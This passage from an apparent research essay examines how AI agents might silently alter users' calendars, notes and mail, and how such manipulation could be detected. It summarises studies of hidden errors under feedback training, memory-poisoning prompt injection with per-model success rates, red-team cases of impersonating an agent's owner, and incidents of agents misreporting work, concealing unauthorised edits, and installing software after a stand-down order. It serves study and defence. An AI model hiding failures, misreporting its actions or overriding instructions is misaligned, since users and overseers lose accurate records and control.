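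Stille and colleagues summarise other experiments in which participants were even more resistant. In laboratory studies with filmed crimes, at most 6% of participants failed to notice that the researchers had switched their choice from a line-up. A day later, only two of 37 people chose differently, and neither chose the substituted face. When researchers altered people's answers about their own past misbehaviour, participants accepted only about 10% of the changes. Strandberg and colleagues discuss an earlier study of preferences for faces, in which the effect of a swapped choice was gone after a week.

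These results vary too widely to give a single rate at which people accept altered records. The low figure for past misbehaviour suggests that people are harder to fool about their own lives. An agent would therefore find it harder to convince someone that they had never been married than that a delivery was due on the 13th. Most of what people put in calendars and notes is closer to a delivery date than to a marriage.

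### Why nobody checks

Risko and colleagues attribute their results partly to people making less effort to remember what they write down, because they know they can look it up later. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, give the example of a shopping list. Someone who has a list tends to remember the items less well. If somebody else then adds an item, the shopper has little memory to check it against.

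People write things down because they expect to forget them, so not recognising a calendar entry seems normal, even though it could be a sign that the entry was altered. Pereira and colleagues connect this with research on childhood memories, in which people became more willing to believe that an event had happened to them after hearing that it was common and often forgotten.

Finally, people accept altered records because they trust the file. Text files do not normally change by themselves, and everyone in these experiments had just seen theirs work correctly three times. When people cannot clearly remember something that the file records, it is reasonable for them to go with the file. The same habit makes calendars useful, and it nearly always gives the right result.

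The experiments by Pereira and colleagues support parts of this account. People who expected to lose their file presumably tried harder to remember the words, and they caught more of the false ones. But the researchers cannot rule out that being handed the file after all also made them suspicious. Their other two experiments lowered trust in the file directly, and acceptance of the false word fell. Neither set of experiments tested the excuse for forgetting by itself.

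There is also some doubt about how much people really forget. *Let it go*, a paper about reminders, notes that people do worse when a trusted reminder unexpectedly disappears, but that this does not prove they had stopped storing the information. They may have stored it but relied on the reminder to bring it to mind.

Sagana and colleagues' results are harder to explain by weak memory, because their participants could recall the original ratings well and still missed most of the changes. In Johansson and colleagues' experiment, the swap came within seconds of the choice. Both results make more sense if people often don't compare a record with their memory until something prompts them to. Weak memory would then be a second obstacle, which matters once they try to compare. The two obstacles need different safeguards. A prompt might help with a choice the user made this morning, but it would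 do little for a delivery date the user never tried to remember, which has to be checked against another copy.

The supplier case has both obstacles. The colleague's question gives the user a reason to check, but the user checks by looking at the note and the calendar again. The two records agree, and the user's only evidence against them is a faint memory of the supplier's offer.

### From word lists to a real calendar

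Most of the participants were university students, but Pereira and colleagues got similar results in their two larger experiments, which recruited adults online. Participants had nothing at stake in their answers, so they had little reason to check carefully. A tenant who could lose a flat might look up the landlord's letter, but the Waterloo participants had no such document to consult.

The false entry was probably harder to spot in the word lists than it would be in a real calendar. The words were unrelated, so an added word couldn't contradict the others, whereas a meeting in Paris an hour after one in London would stand out. People also choose what to put in a calendar and often know why it matters, while the students had to type in every word they heard.

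The students, however, checked the words less than a minute after typing them, and Risko and colleagues expect people to do worse after days or months. Earlier research on misleading information also found that people become easier to mislead as more time passes after the original event. The students had only one false word in one file, whereas an agent could make several records agree, as in the supplier case. None of these experiments tested whether people find two matching false records more convincing than one.

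None of these studies tested the removal of an entry either. Removal may be even harder to notice, since it leaves nothing to look unfamiliar, but that is a guess from the proposed mechanism. The same goes for hiding messages or changing their order.

The participants also didn't know that anybody else could edit their answers or files, unless the researchers told them. The user of an AI agent knows that the agent can, which might make the user more watchful, as the warnings did in the Waterloo experiments. It might also give the user another innocent explanation for an unfamiliar date, because someone who has asked an assistant to keep the calendar up to date will expect some entries to change.

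## Why an agent might alter a user's records, and what agents have done

People's readiness to accept altered records becomes a problem only if something leads an agent to alter them. Training may have given the agent a reason to hide things, an outsider may have planted instructions in something it read, or someone with authority over it, such as the user's employer, may have told it to make the change.

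### When hiding something helps the user

An assistant can have reason to hide things from a user even if their goals match exactly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical game between a person and an AI assistant. Both players receive the same reward, so the assistant gains nothing at the person's expense. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. The game is partially observable, meaning each player may see only part of what is going on. For example, the assistant might see an error message in a log that the person never opens.

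In this game, an action is observation interference if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it without knowing anything else about the world, but could not do the reverse. For example, a full list of hotels is more informative than the same list with three names removed, because nobody can recover the missing names from the shorter list alone.

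This definition depends on how much information an entry gives, not on whether it is true. An assistant that always wrote 13 March in the calendar, regardless of the date the supplier offered, would be interfering because the entry would reveal nothing about the offer. If it instead always added ten days to the real date, it would not be interfering, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the real date, but the entry would still mislead a user who didn't know the rule. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for a related reason. They prove that a person who knows how the assistant behaves can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with less certainty, however much the assistant hides. Users of real agents seldom know an agent's behavior that well.

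One reason an assistant might interfere is to pass on information that only it has. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The assistant knows which of the ten versions work with the user's other software. It can hide any combination of them, which gives it 1,024 possible actions, and all of these count as interference except hiding nothing. The best action is to hide the versions that won't work, so that the user picks one that will.

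The assistant would not need to hide the incompatible versions if it could tell the user which versions work. But Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time to read and that the user and assistant may misunderstand each other, so they expect interference to matter even where the assistant can send text. They also show that whether hiding versions counts as interference depends on what the user knows. If the user knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, the user learns more from the short list than from the full one.

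An assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, and the user slightly prefers one. Later, the assistant will have to choose for the user between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips. In the researchers' example, this later choice is worth ten points to the user and the first is worth one. By making one of the two ordinary machines look like a graphics machine, the assistant can learn from the user's first choice which kind the user prefers.

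This benefits the user, but it works only if the user believes a false description, so it is the closest example to environment-level manipulation. The incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can freely tell each other what they know.

### A case where less information gives a better result

The remaining incentive is to spare an error-prone user a hard choice. Emmons and colleagues model such a user with Boltzmann rationality, a common model in which the user usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. In their version, if the better of two options is worth d points more than the other, the user picks it with probability e^d / (e^d + 1), where e is about 2.718. If the options are equal in value, the user picks each with probability 50%.

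In their example, a user must run a command with one of two settings. One setting is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the user the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which names the better setting but leaves out its value. A user who reads the summary knows only that the better setting is worth 4 points on average.

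| What the user reads | Difference the user sees | Chance of picking the better setting | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, both cases averaged | 7 or 1 | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary does better than the manual by 0.07 points, or a little under 2%. A user with the manual sometimes learns that the choice hardly matters and then chooses carelessly, while a user with the summary always chooses as if 4 points were at stake.

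The advantage is small and depends on the user. For someone who chooses almost at random, the manual gives the better result. The calculation also leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which is the more obvious reason to prefer a summary.

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an assistant could hide some of five products before a user chose one. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, and the user could see only one. When the assistant couldn't see any of the other numbers either, hiding products made the user's average result worse. The more of those numbers it could see, the more products it was worth hiding. With a user who chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, so the assistant in effect made the choice. Many people would object to that even if they got a better product.

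Some interference helps the user, so finding that an agent hid something does not prove manipulation. But these results assume an assistant with exactly the user's goals, which nobody can guarantee of a commercial product, so they do not justify interference by real agents. A filter that the user knows about is not environment-level manipulation, and Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could reveal when they interfere and let users override it.

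### Rewarded for looking successful

In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant has good reason to reveal its failures. It tries to install software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user must then decide whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the user should not run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the user can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which gains half a point on average. An assistant that shares the user's goals therefore turns logging on.

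Training can produce the opposite behaviour. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an assistant's work and training makes the assistant more likely to act in the ways they preferred. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when those people see only part of the work, training favours whatever looks best to them.

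Lang and colleagues describe two ways that training an assistant on appearances can go wrong. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the assistant causes the evaluator to overestimate its work more than the best possible assistant would, and also looks better to the evaluator than that assistant. The second is overjustification, in which the assistant does worse work to avoid being underrated, for example by spending too much effort on showing what it did. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best and the behaviour that is best differ, training on appearances must lead to at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

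In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried to install the software, which is less bad than a failed installation.

The incentive to hide the error can be strong. Suppose an evaluator values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 because nobody will know to fix it, and no attempt at 0. If the evaluator believes that one in ten empty logs hides a failure, they will value an empty log at −0.6, much better than the −5 for an honest error message. Hiding the error leads to a worse rating only if the evaluator believes that more than five in six empty logs hide a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained assistants on feedback from simulated evaluators, the assistants switched from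 hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves the log empty, and an evaluator who distrusts empty logs pushes the assistant to produce long logs that the evaluator doesn't want to read.

Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting the training to account for what the evaluator couldn't see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors, because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to show that hiding errors was bad. The adjustment also requires knowing what evaluators believe when they see a given log, which a developer could only estimate.

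This theory could explain the supplier case. An assistant that learned in training that failed bookings lose approval and tidy records gain it might keep tidying records in everyday use, where nobody is scoring it. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone. But the theory explains only why an agent would hide things that affect how its own work looks, not why it would change a tenant's lease deadline to keep the tenant in the flat. An investigator could therefore start with records related to tasks the agent failed to complete.

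The examples are deliberately small, and they show that the incentive can exist but not how common it is. Lang and colleagues also leave out systems that tell people directly about the results of their own actions, such as one that manages a person's savings and falsely tells them the balance is growing.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

A prompt injection can take effect long after the agent has read it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested this in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), using assistants that keep notes about their users between conversations. They hid text in documents that an assistant read for its user, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The text was meant to make the assistant store a false memory, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand of drink or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The simulated attacker could not see or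 edit the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations.

To find wording that worked, the researchers had one language model write candidate texts and another explain why they had failed, over many rounds. This produced a template that could carry any false memory. They tested it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories; 500 were meant to change how the assistant talked or what it believed about the user, and 200 were meant to change what it did with its tools.

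In a separate test, the researchers put 400 false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half the conversations were on a subject related to the false memory. A language model judged whether each assistant had acted on the false memory.

| Model | Stored false memories about behaviour | Stored false memories about actions | Acted on a false memory about actions, once retrieved for a related task |
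|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The storage figures are for assistants that write their own memories. When a separate program decided what to remember, the rates were lower for all six models, though four still had rates of 75% or more for behaviour. The last column does not measure how often the assistants retrieved the memories, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Retrieval rates for related tasks were higher, between 94% and 98%.

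Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false memories about actions mainly by refusing to store them. It rarely stored one, but it acted on most of those that the researchers inserted themselves.

The full attack, in which the assistant stores a false memory, retrieves it and acts on it, worked in 41% to 74% of related conversations about behaviour and in 3% to 66% of related tasks with tools. In unrelated ones it worked at most 5% of the time. The researchers also repeated some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these results show that the attack carries over to real products, but not how often a new one would succeed.

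Some defences helped. One set of optimised instructions stopped Claude and Gemini from storing any of the false memories. With the same instructions, Kimi stored 6.2% of the false memories about behaviour, but this rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

A successful attack corrupts the agent's memory, so the agent acts as if the user preferred a certain brand. The attack does not change the user's notes, calendar, mail or beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues measured what the agents did but did not test whether users came to believe anything false.

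A planted memory could still lead an agent to alter records. If an assistant stored the false note "the user wants reminders from suppliers archived", it might archive the reminder in the supplier case without anyone asking. An investigator would have trouble tracing this, because the log for that day would show the agent following what looked like the user's own preference, and the document that the note came from might be weeks old.

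Planted instructions can also stay outside the agent's memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of AI agents that had their own files and email accounts and shared chat servers with people. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document.

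The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash followed these rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Comparing Ash's memory file with an earlier copy might not have exposed any of this, because the link stayed the same while the linked document changed.

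### Instructions from someone in charge

An agent can also mislead its user by obeying someone else. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from its provider, the company that supplies the underlying model. Both influence what the agent does, and neither has to be the user. For example, an employer that owns the agent managing an employee's schedule could tell it to delete a reminder about claiming overtime. Someone who set up the assistant they share with their partner could tell it to archive a friend's messages.

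One of the 16 cases in *Agents of Chaos* concerns a provider, and none involves an employer or a partner. An agent called Quinn, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, repeatedly stopped mid-answer on politically sensitive subjects, including the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai. The user saw only the message "An unknown error occurred", and no stored record changed. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to the provider, Moonshot AI, because the errors kept coming up on such subjects. If they are right, the provider decided what the user could read, and the error message hid the reason.

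In another case, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner by copying the owner's display name. In a channel where Ash and the researcher had already been talking, Ash noticed the trick because the researcher's account number had not changed. But it accepted the false identity in a new private channel. On the researcher's orders, it then deleted the files that held its memory, settings and records of dealings with people, and gave the researcher administrative access. The real owner could presumably have given the same orders.

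Teaching agents to obey their owners and ignore outsiders would help against planted instructions, but it would not protect a user who isn't the owner. Agents may also fail to tell owners from outsiders. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably keep track of who they were working for, and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last.

If an owner ordered a misleading change, the order would be the best evidence of the change's purpose, but the owner may control the only copy.

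### What agents have done

Apart from accidental file deletions and staged tests of log tampering, most of the cases below involve agents hiding or misreporting their own work, which is much narrower than a campaign to change what a user believes.

In one of the tests in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to alter somebody's stored records. A researcher told the agent, Jarvis, that a bank account number in one of its owner's emails was wrong, and asked it to correct the email. Jarvis had already shown the researcher the email, including the number, and could probably have edited it because it shared storage with the mail server. It refused despite several attempts to persuade it, and said that it would handle mail only through the proper interface. One refusal is weak evidence that agents are safe in this respect, because a later attempt might succeed. Several researchers failed to impersonate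 the owner of another agent, Ash, before one of them found a way.

In Ash's best-known failure, a researcher called Natalie, who was not its owner, emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. After Natalie pressed it and approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset the mail program on its own machine, which cut off its access to the account. It then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

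The mail program had changed, but the email stored on the server was still genuine. Ash's report could have left Natalie with a false belief, but nothing in the case suggests that Ash intended this. Ash may have failed to distinguish the program on its machine from the mailbox on the server. Only its statement about the email was false, so the owner, unlike the user in the supplier case, could find the truth by checking the mailbox.

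Shapira and colleagues found other cases in which agents' reports did not match their actions. They warn that people and other agents may base later decisions on these false reports. They were looking for individual failures, so they do not estimate how often such cases occur.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an early version edited files it had no permission to edit and then kept the changes out of the change history. In internal testing, early versions attempted to conceal forbidden actions in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, and none by the final version. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use.

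This case is closer than Ash's to environment-level manipulation, because anyone who relied on the change history would wrongly conclude that nobody had made the edits. There is also some evidence of purpose, since Anthropic found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion in the model's internal activity during such episodes. Anthropic is nevertheless fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. If so, the model was trying to hide how it had done its work, and there is no sign of a wider effort to mislead anyone.

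An agent can also make sweeping changes that neither its user nor an attacker asked for. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university laboratory. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run any command on its machine that didn't need administrator rights. When the scientist in charge asked about a new software tool, the agent recommended installing it immediately. A second agent reviewed the first one's work using a different model, and it objected. The scientist decided to wait, and the first agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down.

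Six hours later, the scientist forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem with the laboratory's system. The scientist replied "continué", meaning the agent should keep talking. The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once. Within about twelve minutes it had installed 107 add-ons, overwritten the list of its own skills and tried to run a command that required administrator rights, which the machine blocked. The scientist then told it to stop.

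The logs clearly show the changes. These changes made a record inaccurate, because the list no longer included any of the agent's 17 original skills. Nothing suggests that the agent did this to mislead anyone.

Why the agent acted is less clear. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the thread led it to give more weight to a general instruction to be resourceful than to the specific order to stand down. They do not claim that the thread caused the incident, because the agent had already favoured the tool, its instructions conflicted, and "continué" was ambiguous. They use "ambient persuasion" as a provisional name for cases where ordinary content comes before an unauthorised action.

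The agent gave two different explanations afterwards. Without being asked, it told the reviewing agent that the process had failed because required software was missing. In a later structured interview, it described the same events as a breach of policy. An investigator who heard only one of these accounts could have misjudged what kind of failure it was, so an agent's own explanation is poor evidence of purpose.

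Cuadros and Maiga relied mainly on system logs, command history and messages between agents. In its first check, about 18 hours after the incident, the reviewing agent found and removed one unauthorised package. Only a more thorough examination days later revealed the 107 add-ons and the overwritten list.

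## What research on coercive control teaches about detection

Police, social workers and researchers have long dealt with people who manipulate someone they live with, whereas no one has yet had to investigate prolonged manipulation by an AI agent. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of behaviour that one person uses to dominate another, often a partner. The abuser often has the victim's passwords, knows their routines and can explain away any single act. An agent with access to someone's mail and calendar is in a similar position, so the ways people have missed or recognised this abuse can suggest what could go wrong when investigating an agent.

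### From incidents to patterns

The American sociologist Evan Stark gave the concept of coercive control its present form in a 2007 book. He defines it as calculated conduct, almost always by men against women, that combines repeated physical abuse with intimidation, isolation and control (quoted in Barlow and Walklate, 2025, *Learning Lessons from the Criminalisation of Coercive and Controlling Behaviour*). The control can extend to who a partner phones, what they wear and what they eat. *The technification of domestic abuse* (Sugiura, Button and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers have found such behaviour in women as well as men, although the victims in its own research were overwhelmingly women.

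Coercive control is easy to miss when each act is examined alone. Someone who asks where their partner has been may only be curious. Asking every evening, checking the answer against the phone's location and withholding money when the two don't match suggests control. Sugiura and colleagues point out that one couple may use a location app to arrange where to meet, while in another couple one partner uses it to stalk the other. The tenant's calendar raised the same difficulty, because an honest edit and a manipulative one left identical records.

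England and Wales made coercive control a crime in December 2015. Prosecutors must show that the accused repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced someone they were personally connected to, that this had a serious effect on that person, and that the accused knew or ought to have known it would. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused wanted the effect. An inquiry into an agent could similarly ask whether the developer ought to have known that a series of altered records would mislead users. That may be easier to establish than what the agent was trying to do.

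Researchers agree less about how to measure coercive control. A literature review found 22 definitions and measures, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Technology-facilitated coercive control*. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Stalker's Paradise* that the Composite Abuse Scale, an established questionnaire on partner abuse in general, and similar materials did not consider how abusers use technology. A survivor could therefore answer every question truthfully without revealing that a partner had been deleting their messages.

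### What police officers miss

*Putting Coercive Control into Practice* (Barlow et al., 2020) was the first study of how police used the new offence of coercive control. It covered all 18,978 domestic abuse crimes that one force in north-west England recorded between January 2016 and June 2017. Officers recorded only 156 of these (0.8%) as coercive control. They took no further action in 30.1% of those cases because of difficulties with the evidence, a much higher share than for assault or criminal damage.

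The researchers also read a sample of cases in which someone had assaulted and injured a partner. Barlow and Walklate report that officers could or should have recorded coercive control as well in at least 87% of them. (The 2020 paper gives the sample size as 91 cases, the 2025 paper as 156.) This suggests that coercive control isn't simply rare, although one officer gave the researchers that explanation in a later study. Much of the evidence was already in police files, but officers who were looking for injuries had passed over it. One officer admitted to having "total tunnel vision" for physical violence. Another remembered panicking when a job came in with a note that it might be coercive control.

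Recording has since improved. Police in England and Wales recorded 4,246 offences of coercive control in 2016/17 and 43,774 in 2022/23. The later figure is still only about 3% of the 1.4 million domestic abuse crimes they recorded in a year.

The questions officers ask also affect what they find. At most domestic abuse calls, they fill in a risk questionnaire, which for years was a form called DASH. Myhill (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found that the answers depended partly on which officer was asking. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling behaviour and weakest for those about physical injuries, which an officer can usually see.

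The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, developed a replacement called DARA that asks more about control. It first tried the form in three forces in 2017. More victims disclosed coercive behaviour, according to Police Professional's *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool*. The College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (2022) reported a 38% increase in the proportion of officers who reached the same decision about risk as an expert. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how good the officers became. Rises from 40% to 55% and from 60% to 83% are both increases of about 38%, and the expert could also be wrong.

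Better forms and training have limits. An evaluation for the College of Policing found that the first version of a training course improved some measures of officers' knowledge of coercive control but left others unchanged. DASH is still the most widely used form, according to Research in Practice, which summarises research for social workers. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* describes any risk assessment as a snapshot, which makes it poorly suited to capturing a pattern of behaviour.

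Software could in principle search police records for patterns that officers miss. But Turner and colleagues, cited by Research in Practice, argue that the DASH answers do not make their predictive models more accurate. Myhill's findings suggest one possible reason, which is that a program trained on these forms lacks whatever officers failed to ask or write down.

Someone investigating an agent could make the same mistake as the officers. If they ask only whether the delivery date is wrong, they will find one wrong date and correct it. To find a pattern, they would have to ask what else the agent changed that week, and whether the changes all supported the same false belief.

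### An abuser with a valid login

For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. All the survivors were women, and all but one no longer lived with their abuser. The researchers identified 27 kinds of attack, most of which required no advanced computing skills.

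Researchers call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary", where UI means user interface, the ordinary screens and buttons of a program. The abuser logs in with the right password and then does only what those screens allow any user to do. Often the abuser didn't need to break in. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 28 described victims who had shared a password while the relationship was still good. Other abusers knew the victim well enough to guess the answers to security questions.

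Nine survivors said that their abuser had found and deleted evidence of the abuse. One survivor's abuser claimed that her phone needed an update, forced her to reveal the password and deleted the journal she kept on it. Another participant's abuser pretended to be her, contacted her potential employers and sabotaged the meetings she had set up. An agent with permission to send mail and edit a calendar would have the access needed to do the same.

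An agent is in some ways better placed to mislead the user than these abusers are, because the user gave it access willingly, expects it to make changes and may have asked it to read every message. Freed and colleagues suggest that online services could learn to distinguish an abuser's behaviour from the victim's and flag suspicious sessions. A similar method might separate an agent's edits from the user's, but it would not show which of the agent's edits were misleading, because the user wanted it to make edits.

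The interviews also show how easily people can suspect the wrong cause. Fifteen participants suspected that the abuser had installed something on a device to spy on the victim, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases. Some survivors thought the abuser had almost magical powers. Many of the attacks that Freed and colleagues describe had ordinary explanations, such as a shared phone plan, a location service left switched on or an old password. An investigator who suspects an agent should likewise check ordinary explanations first, including that another person uses the account.

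### How a clinic investigates

Some cities have clinics where volunteers with computer security training help survivors find out who has access to their devices and accounts. The Clinic to End Tech Abuse in New York follows a procedure that Havron and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Account Security Interfaces* (Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

A consultant first asks what the client is worried about and which devices and accounts they use. Together they use special tools and the accounts' security pages to look for signs of access by someone else. Most appointments are remote, so the client reads out what is on the screen while the consultant opens the same page in another account to give directions. Finally, the consultant explains what the client could change. The client decides whether to do it, ideally after making a safety plan with a social worker who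 knows the history of the abuse.

Daffalla and colleagues searched 220 transcripts of these appointments and analysed 28, involving 22 survivors and 19 consultants. In one, a consultant asked a client to check the recovery phone number on her Google account. It was her husband's, which might have let him back in even after she changed the password. Another client found that an unfamiliar mail program had access to her Gmail and wondered whether her partner was responsible.

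Many entries had innocent explanations. One client worried about a second Mac on a list of devices, and the consultant explained that a single computer can appear twice if its owner uses two browsers. Another saw an iPhone that had been switched off in a box for months. The consultants were sometimes confused too, especially when a company had redesigned its pages. One client, whose partner had been logged into her Facebook account and reading her messages, said she hadn't known she could check which devices were logged in.

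Much of this procedure would work for a suspected agent. The user and a helper could list every person and program with access to the mail and calendar, along with the rules and schedules each has set up. They could then review recent changes and check which ones the user remembers requesting. In the supplier case, the user checked the delivery date without help and found two records that agreed. A helper would have had no reason to trust those records and might have suggested phoning the supplier.

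### How gaslighting might work

Gaslighting is a tactic abusers use to make people doubt their own memory or judgement. Its boundaries are unclear. The systematic review *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence* found that researchers most often defined it as manipulation and only occasionally as a form of control.

In *A theoretical framework for studying the phenomenon of gaslighting*, Klein, Wood and Bartz (2025) propose that gaslighting works through ordinary learning. They draw partly on the theory of prediction error minimisation, which holds that people constantly predict what will happen and learn by revising their beliefs when a prediction fails. People also rely on those close to them to check their view of themselves and the world, as *Workplace gaslighting* explains in its summary of the theory, and a gaslighter exploits that trust.

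Gaslighting starts when the gaslighter does something the target doesn't expect from a loved one, and the target looks for an explanation. According to Discover Magazine's *Gaslighters Take Over the Learning Process, Making Their Targets Question Themselves*, the gaslighter uses these moments to teach the target that their own perception is at fault. For example, a man who has broken a promise might insist that he never made it and that his partner is always forgetting things. If this happens often enough, the partner may come to expect to be wrong.

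The researchers have not yet validated their new theory. Klein told McGill University that gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, though later studies might show that past trauma or certain attachment styles make some people more vulnerable.

If the theory is right, altered records might have a similar effect. A user who remembers a date as 3 March and then reads 13 March in the calendar is also surprised, and the easiest explanation is a faulty memory, even if no one accuses them of being forgetful. The user would learn little from one such surprise, but dozens over several months might lead them to stop consulting their memory and rely even more on the agent. However, the theory is about trust in a person, and no study has shown that trust in a calendar or an assistant can work the same way.

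In the supplier case, the user came to doubt a colleague instead. That resembles isolation, one of the tactics in Stark's definition, because it weakens the user's trust in someone who could have corrected the mistake. The colleague's objection would have been more useful if the user had kept a paper list of each time the records disagreed with someone's memory. A long list might prompt the user to ask for help, even if each disagreement is easy to dismiss on its own.

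### A rule against silent changes

Product designers can make gaslighting harder. *Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), an IBM guide for people who build technology, illustrates this with two invented cases based on research and on conversations with victims and experts.

Rob turns the heating up to 22 degrees. His partner, Angus, uses a phone to turn it back down to 17, and they repeat this all afternoon. Rob is cold and begins to wonder whether he only imagined changing the temperature. If the thermostat showed who last changed the setting and when, Rob would know what was happening. The guide also recommends a manual control that would let Rob limit the changes.

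In the other case, Julie messages John to ask whether she can spend the day with friends, and he agrees. While she is out, he deletes the messages. When she returns, he demands to know where she has been, and she can't find the conversation that would prove he agreed. John persuades her that she imagined it. Burne James and colleagues say that an app that lets people delete messages should at least make the deletion obvious to the others in the conversation.

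Their checklist bars any user from changing the "truth" or history. Under other items, a product should clearly show when someone has changed a record, and notify everyone who shares a device or service about changes to it. Many products fall short of this. Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, note that abusers who control a smart home can delete its usage history, which lowers their risk of getting caught.

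The rule would need adjusting for agents, which often act through the user's own account. If an agent moved an appointment, a label reading "changed by you" would be technically accurate but misleading. The calendar would have to name the agent and show the old date next to the new one. A notice would also have to reach the user by a route the agent can't interfere with, because an agent that manages the inbox could archive an email about its own edits.

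Burne James and colleagues admit that notifying everyone can conflict with privacy, because a victim may need to hide plans from an abuser who shares the account. They would let users decide what to share. They did not test whether products that follow their guide reduce abuse, and they describe themselves as technologists with no special expertise in domestic abuse.

### Whether account-activity logs help

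Many services offer account-activity logs, a partial remedy that the clinic's consultants relied on heavily. An unfamiliar phone in the log, or a login from a country where the abuser lived, sometimes confirmed a survivor's suspicion. One woman who was getting divorced took screenshots as evidence.

Login logs can also be wrong. Daffalla and colleagues tested those at Google, Apple, Facebook and WhatsApp and found that, at all four, a person without much technical skill could either keep a login out of the log or make it appear to come from a different device.

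Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, extended the tests to 100 popular services. They set up their own accounts, logged in from one computer as the user and from another as an intruder, and checked what the user could see. They found no log or notice at 29 services. They may have missed some, because they searched each website for at most 30 minutes and did not test mobile apps. They later noticed a log in Gmail that they had overlooked.

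The other 71 services had 200 logs and notices between them. The table shows the most useful detail a user could get from each service, first when the intruder's computer reported accurate details about itself and then when the researchers made it report false ones.

| Most useful detail the user could rely on | Services, with honest details | Services, with false details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
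| Date and time | 4 | 45 |
| Location | 4 | 1 |
| Type of browser or operating system | 17 | 3 |
| Exact version or device model | 38 | 14 |
| Serial number or similar | 2 | 2 |

Sixty-one services showed a location or device details. At 41 of them (67%), the researchers could falsify this information so thoroughly that the user could rely only on the login time, which helps only people who remember when they used the account. Five services warned users that some of the details might be inaccurate.

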